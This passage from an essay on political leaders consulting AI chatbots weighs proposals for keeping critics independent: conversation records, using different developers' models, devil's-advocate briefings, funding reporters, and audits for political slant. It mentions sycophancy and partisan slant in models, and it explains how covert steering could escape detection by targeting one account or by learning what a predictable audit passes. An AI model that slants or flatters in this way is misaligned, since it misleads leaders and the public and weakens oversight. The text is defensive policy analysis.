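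The order restricted access, and nobody has suggested that Washington wanted different answers. But it shows that one government can take a tool away from another country's ministers and their critics on the same day. Such a government could also ask for changes to the tool's answers, which would be harder to notice. If a Danish minister and her opponents had asked ChatGPT how far Trump would go while he was demanding Greenland, they would all have been consulting a company that his administration regulates.

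A leader usually has less influence over foreign AI companies than over national ones. The prime minister of Slovenia has no contracts or export licences to use as leverage over OpenAI, and OpenAI has little reason to care who wins an argument about Slovenian hospitals. A national AI company that depended on government contracts would be easier to influence. Relying on a foreign model therefore protects critics from their own leader on domestic matters, but it exposes both sides to the government of the country where the model is made. That exposure is greatest in disputes with that country, when the leader most needs critics with their own information. Kristersson consults a French chatbot as well as an American one, which gives Sweden a little protection if the two differ on the point in question.

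AI companies mislead people more often through carelessness than on purpose. Free Systems suspected that models would do worse in countries where AI companies have less policy expertise and fewer relationships with reliable sources. American reporters and the company's own staff notice a slant about American politics. Models went into a Japanese national election with a similar slant about the parties, and it took a research project to find it.

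### Would somebody notice?

Wide use is a safeguard. Millions of people use these systems, many of them enjoy catching a chatbot in an error, and its owner's rivals have good reason to publicise one. Ordinary users exposed all three Grok incidents without a subpoena, two of them within two days, and journalists spread the news.

The chance that someone exposes a slanted answer depends on how many people see it. Suppose one user in 10,000 would recognise the slant and say so publicly. If a million people receive the answer, exposure is practically certain. If only twenty people ask the question in a year, the chance is about 0.2%. People who ask rare questions tend to know more. If one in ten of them could recognise the slant, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty could. But an expert who gets a wrong answer about a foreign army's shell supply will probably put it down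 to the chatbot's ignorance, correct it in her own notes and tell nobody.

A small slant is hard to detect even on a popular question. Suppose a model used to favour one side of a trade dispute in 50% of its answers and now does so in 60%. Because chatbots' answers vary, no single user could detect the change. A newsroom would need roughly 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after to be reasonably sure of it, and few newsrooms save old answers. A blatant change is much easier to notice. The Grok user who asked about baseball and got an answer about South Africa could tell from that one answer that something was wrong.

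Steering could also target one person. A company can usually tell which account a question comes from, so an insider could slant the answers to a prime minister's office and leave everyone else's alone. Public testing would not detect this. It is less dangerous in one respect than a slant that reaches everybody, because reporters and rivals would still get unslanted answers and could use them to contradict the prime minister. But they would first have to learn what the chatbot had told her, which outsiders rarely do.

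## What would keep a leader's critics independent?

A reporter may know more than a prime minister's chatbot, but she can't correct its answer if she doesn't know what it was. A record of the conversation would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the reporter's own chatbot made the same mistake. The table lists the main proposals and the failures each could address.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Adopted anywhere? |
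|---|---|---|
| Keep and disclose leaders' chatbot conversations | Critics find out too late | Yes, in part, in Britain and the United States |
| Use different developers' models in government, legislature and press | Shared errors, steering | Not as a rule, though some institutions differ by accident |
| Have someone argue the opposite case | Sycophancy | Yes, in Israeli and American intelligence |
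| Fund first-hand reporting and nonpartisan research | Shared errors | Yes, in several countries |
| Give critics the strongest models | Critics find out too late | Partly, in the US Congress |
| Audit models for political slant | Steering | Mostly by outside researchers |

### Records of what leaders ask

*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, explains that the Freedom of Information Act covers the prompts and answers that officials produce for work. If the chatbot keeps past conversations, officials must search them when a request covers them. They can't withhold an answer because it is inaccurate, which helps critics who are looking for bad advice. But they can refuse for other reasons, such as cost or national security, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) refused a request for ministers' chatbot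 records.

American federal agencies follow a narrower rule under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if an official saves it in an agency system and shares it or uses it for official business, but not if she keeps it only for her own convenience. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether a neighbouring army will fight, closes the window and writes a memo recommending a threat. Her reliance on the answer is a reason to treat the exchange as a record, but her agency decides, and it may never learn that she asked. Even if the exchange is a record, the agency may be allowed to destroy it once the memo is written.

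In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use protect their decisions from oversight. In *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws*, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition (2026) argues for releasing prompts as well as answers. A prompt helps determine the answer, so the public should be able to see it, just as it can learn which people helped to write a policy. The South Korean president's post about Cabinet meetings did not include the prompt.

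A different law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the US president. His own Justice Department concluded in April 2026 that it was unconstitutional. In May a federal judge, John Bates, ruled that the White House must keep following it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). American Oversight, a watchdog group that brought the case, lists the White House Office, the National Security Council and all the president's advisers among those the order covers. The list does not mention the president, so it is unclear how well the order protects questions that Trump typed himself.

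A case from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, suggests how much an official's chatbot logs can reveal. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT logs of the city manager, Lee Spell, who had the chatbot turn another county's draft rules on data centres into a local law. The council passed it unanimously. Wilkins's *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Spell had not held the public hearing that state law requires, and that he later asked the chatbot to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law". The logs, which contained as many as 1,974 conversations, showed what had happened, but only after the council had voted.

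### Secrecy and evasion

Some questions can't be made public immediately. Publishing Trump's question about capturing Maduro the next day would have warned Maduro. One solution is to let a small cross-party group of legislators with security clearance read the record within days, and to publish it after a fixed period, perhaps one year for domestic subjects and longer for military ones. The US congressional intelligence committees and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already handle secrets in roughly this way.

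This would correct errors earlier, but only if legislators read the papers. Before the 2002 vote on Iraq, every senator could read the full classified estimate in a secure room, and reportedly only about six did. Legislators who find an error in secret papers also can't tell the public. They would have to persuade the leader privately or refuse to approve funding.

A more serious objection is that leaders will stop writing things down. British ministers and officials have long said this about freedom of information, but a committee of MPs that examined the complaint in 2012 could not conclude with certainty that it was true. It is harder for a prime minister to avoid leaving a trace with a commercial chatbot than with a human adviser, because her questions go to a company's computers. She can still use a private account, turn off the history or have a friend ask for her. A rule could cover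 any conversation about government business, on any account, but enforcing it would depend on leaders being honest about their private accounts.

Disclosure might also discourage the best questions. If a leader asks a chatbot whether the government should do the opposite of what it plans, as Sweden's prime minister has done, an opposition party could turn the question into an embarrassing headline. Delaying publication reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

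Answering requests also takes staff time. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that British government bodies are receiving record numbers of requests. Part of the extra work comes from people who use AI to write long, inaccurate ones.

### Different models for different institutions

If a government, its legislature and its newspapers used models from different developers, an employee who slanted one model could not mislead all three. This would protect them less against honest mistakes, because leading models from different developers make many of the same ones.

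In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance, describes trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer isn't easy to find. Models from different countries also offer some protection against a government that pressures its own AI companies. Bryson adds that somebody has to check the sources a chatbot names, because it may not have based its answer on them, and that this takes money and staff.

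Critics who use a different AI product from the government's may still be relying on the same company's models. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, Redbox, the British government's own chatbot, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A newspaper using ChatGPT could therefore have been relying on a model closely related to the officials' without knowing it. Since then the Cabinet Office has been moving to Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice has bought ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. These purchases have created some variety, but nobody planned it to protect the government's critics.

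A government also should not tell newspapers which AI to use. It could publish the names of the models that the leader's office relies on, so that critics can choose others. This would cost almost nothing, but foreign intelligence services would also learn which models to attack.

### Someone to argue the opposite case

A leader's office could require every AI briefing to come with a second one arguing the opposite. This would counter sycophancy, because the leader would see good arguments against a plan even if she asked only for arguments in favour. People have long given this job to a colleague, known as a devil's advocate, and psychologists have tested whether this works.

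In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment at Berkeley with groups of four. Some groups had no dissenter, some had a member who really disagreed, and some had a devil's advocate. The real dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments, but only the real dissenter believed them. *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* quotes findings that real dissent led to more original thinking, more attention to the opposite view and more changes of mind. The devil's advocate prompted people to think of further reasons for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissent with three versions of the devil's advocate role, and real dissent did better than all of them.

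*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members favoured different options at the start were less likely to look only for information that supported their preference. Appointing a devil's advocate helped less than having members who disagreed.

Other experiments are more favourable to devil's advocates. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less prone to keep putting money into a losing option when their members already disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role seems to work best when it brings out existing disagreement,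 so a leader would do better to keep an official who really opposes the plan than to appoint a loyal one to pretend to.

A chatbot told to argue the other side is a devil's advocate, and the leader knows that nobody is making its arguments out of conviction. It might still do better than a colleague in the role, since AI has out-persuaded champion debaters, but the experiments on devil's advocates used people. Its briefing may also repeat a factual error in the original AI advice. If both briefings list 400 working tanks for a neighbour that has 900, the leader could hear two opposing arguments based on the same wrong number.

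A chatbot can also undervalue real dissent. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to a university research institute, but 0.58 when attributed to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power, because the model rated the second attribution implausible. Many people would instead take an opponent's concession more seriously. This is one example from a small test, but an aide who uses AI to sort criticism could miss the most informative kind, which comes from people expected to agree.

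Some governments have made it an official job to challenge intelligence assessments. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit's head reportedly warned about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, and his superiors did not act. In the United States, a 2004 law requires intelligence agencies to carry out alternative analysis. These measures can make sure that someone writes down the opposing case, but a leader can still ignore it.

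Rules for ordinary officials are less demanding. Germany's federal guidelines recommend trying several prompts, and many governments require a "human in the loop". AlgorithmWatch points out that an official can meet that requirement by skimming an answer and approving it. It wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the choices in an AI answer, and concedes that this will slow them down.

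### Paying people to find things out

Paying for first-hand reporting is the best remedy for shared errors, because a reporter with a source inside a foreign army can be right when every model is wrong. Countries already pay for some reporting. In Britain, the BBC funds about 165 reporters at other news organisations to cover local councils. But a leader's most dangerous mistakes are likely to concern foreign governments. Suppose a foreign correspondent costs $300,000 a year, including travel, security and an interpreter. Thirty of them would cost $9 million a year, a small sum for most countries with an army.

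Public funding gives politicians a way to punish reporters. In July 2025 the US Congress, at Trump's request, cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. Fixing the amount for several years and letting an independent board distribute it makes such punishment harder, but a determined majority can still change the law.

Nonpartisan legislative researchers face the same danger. Congress, for example, closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Rebuilding such services would help even if governments didn't use AI. But neither reporters nor researchers work quickly enough to help when a leader makes a decision in an afternoon.

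### The strongest tools for critics

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries that AI could let a small group control the decisions that matter most, a more extreme outcome than one misinformed leader. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to very good AI, so that the executive is not the only branch with it. She would also build tools for fact-checking and forecasting. Her interviewer, Qureshi, summarises her as thinking that the most promising work strengthens both a society's ability to understand events and its checks and balances. She favours such work because it helps against seizures of power, power gained through wealth and other problems that AI could cause.

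In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), Hadshar adds that some tools help even if few people use them. For instance, journalists could use software to search public material such as satellite pictures without needing a new law. She says she is deliberately making only the favourable case.

Strong tools could help critics find a mistake in a government's file sooner, and AI agents could also work through new documents every day. A legislator's agent might read every notice a ministry publishes and flag contradictions with last month's. The legislator would still need to decide how to respond, because citizens who lose a political argument can accept the result more easily if they can follow how people reached it.

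But if equal access gives all critics the same excellent model, they will all miss the same few errors. Hadshar's proposal therefore works best alongside funding for reporting, which gives critics facts that no model has.

### Testing models for political slant

An outside auditor could put the same political questions to every major model each month and save the answers. To detect modest shifts, the auditor would need about 400 answers to each question from each model. With five hundred questions and five models, that would be a million answers a month, costing $10,000 at one cent each. Judging the answers would cost more, unless the auditor used another model, which might have the same slant.

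Auditors cannot test every question a leader might ask. If they can only put questions to the AI, they may miss a slant that appears only on a particular date or for a particular account. Companies have little reason to give outsiders the deeper access needed to find it.

Choosing the auditor is also hard. Hadshar notes that auditing AI companies' models for secret loyalties, or putting the companies under government oversight, could make it easier for a government to abuse its power. Having the legislature pay several auditors, including some chosen by the opposition, would reduce this risk. If the auditors disagreed about what counts as neutral, voters would learn more from seeing all their results than from a single official score.

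### After a change of government

Rules that a well-meaning government writes will pass to its successor. Peterson (2026) models this problem mathematically in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. In the model, a government starts using AI in its administration and adds logs, fixed criteria and regular reviews so that others can check its decisions. Then a new leader takes over, who may want to abuse the system.

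The records make open abuse harder because they show who broke the rules. But the fixed criteria also teach insiders what will pass. The new leader's staff can draft an order against a hostile charity, see why the review flags it, and revise it until it passes. In an older bureaucracy they would have needed the help of many officials, any of whom might have refused or called a newspaper. Peterson combines the two risks as

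chance of abuse = 1 − (1 − chance of open abuse) × (1 − chance of abuse within the rules)

Suppose that with loose rules the chance of open abuse is 50% and the chance of abuse within the rules is 10%, which gives a 55% chance of abuse overall. Moderate rules might change these to 10% and 20%, or 28% overall. Very detailed rules might cut open abuse to 5% but raise abuse within the rules to 40%, which would bring the overall chance back up to 43%.

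Peterson has no data to test this, and he expects the effect to be weaker where AI only gives advice. Keeping a record of a minister's questions should therefore carry less of this risk than letting AI approve permits. Audits of political slant carry more risk, because companies and officials can learn from a predictable test which slants will pass. A model could criticise every party equally often and still leave out the facts about one minister's contracts.

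A hostile government could also use inspection rules against its critics. If a law made everyone in public office hand over their chatbot conversations to an inspector, it would cover opposition legislators too. A new government that controlled the inspector could then read their preparation for a hearing, or identify an official who had spoken to them. The law should therefore cover only ministers and their staff, and the opposition should have a say in choosing the inspector.

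Peterson recommends limiting who can see the results of reviews, keeping the people who test a system separate from those who use it, and giving courts or other bodies the power to reverse abuses quickly. For inspections, quick reversal would mean letting a court block a disputed demand before the inspector reads anything, because a later ruling could not undo what the inspector had learned.
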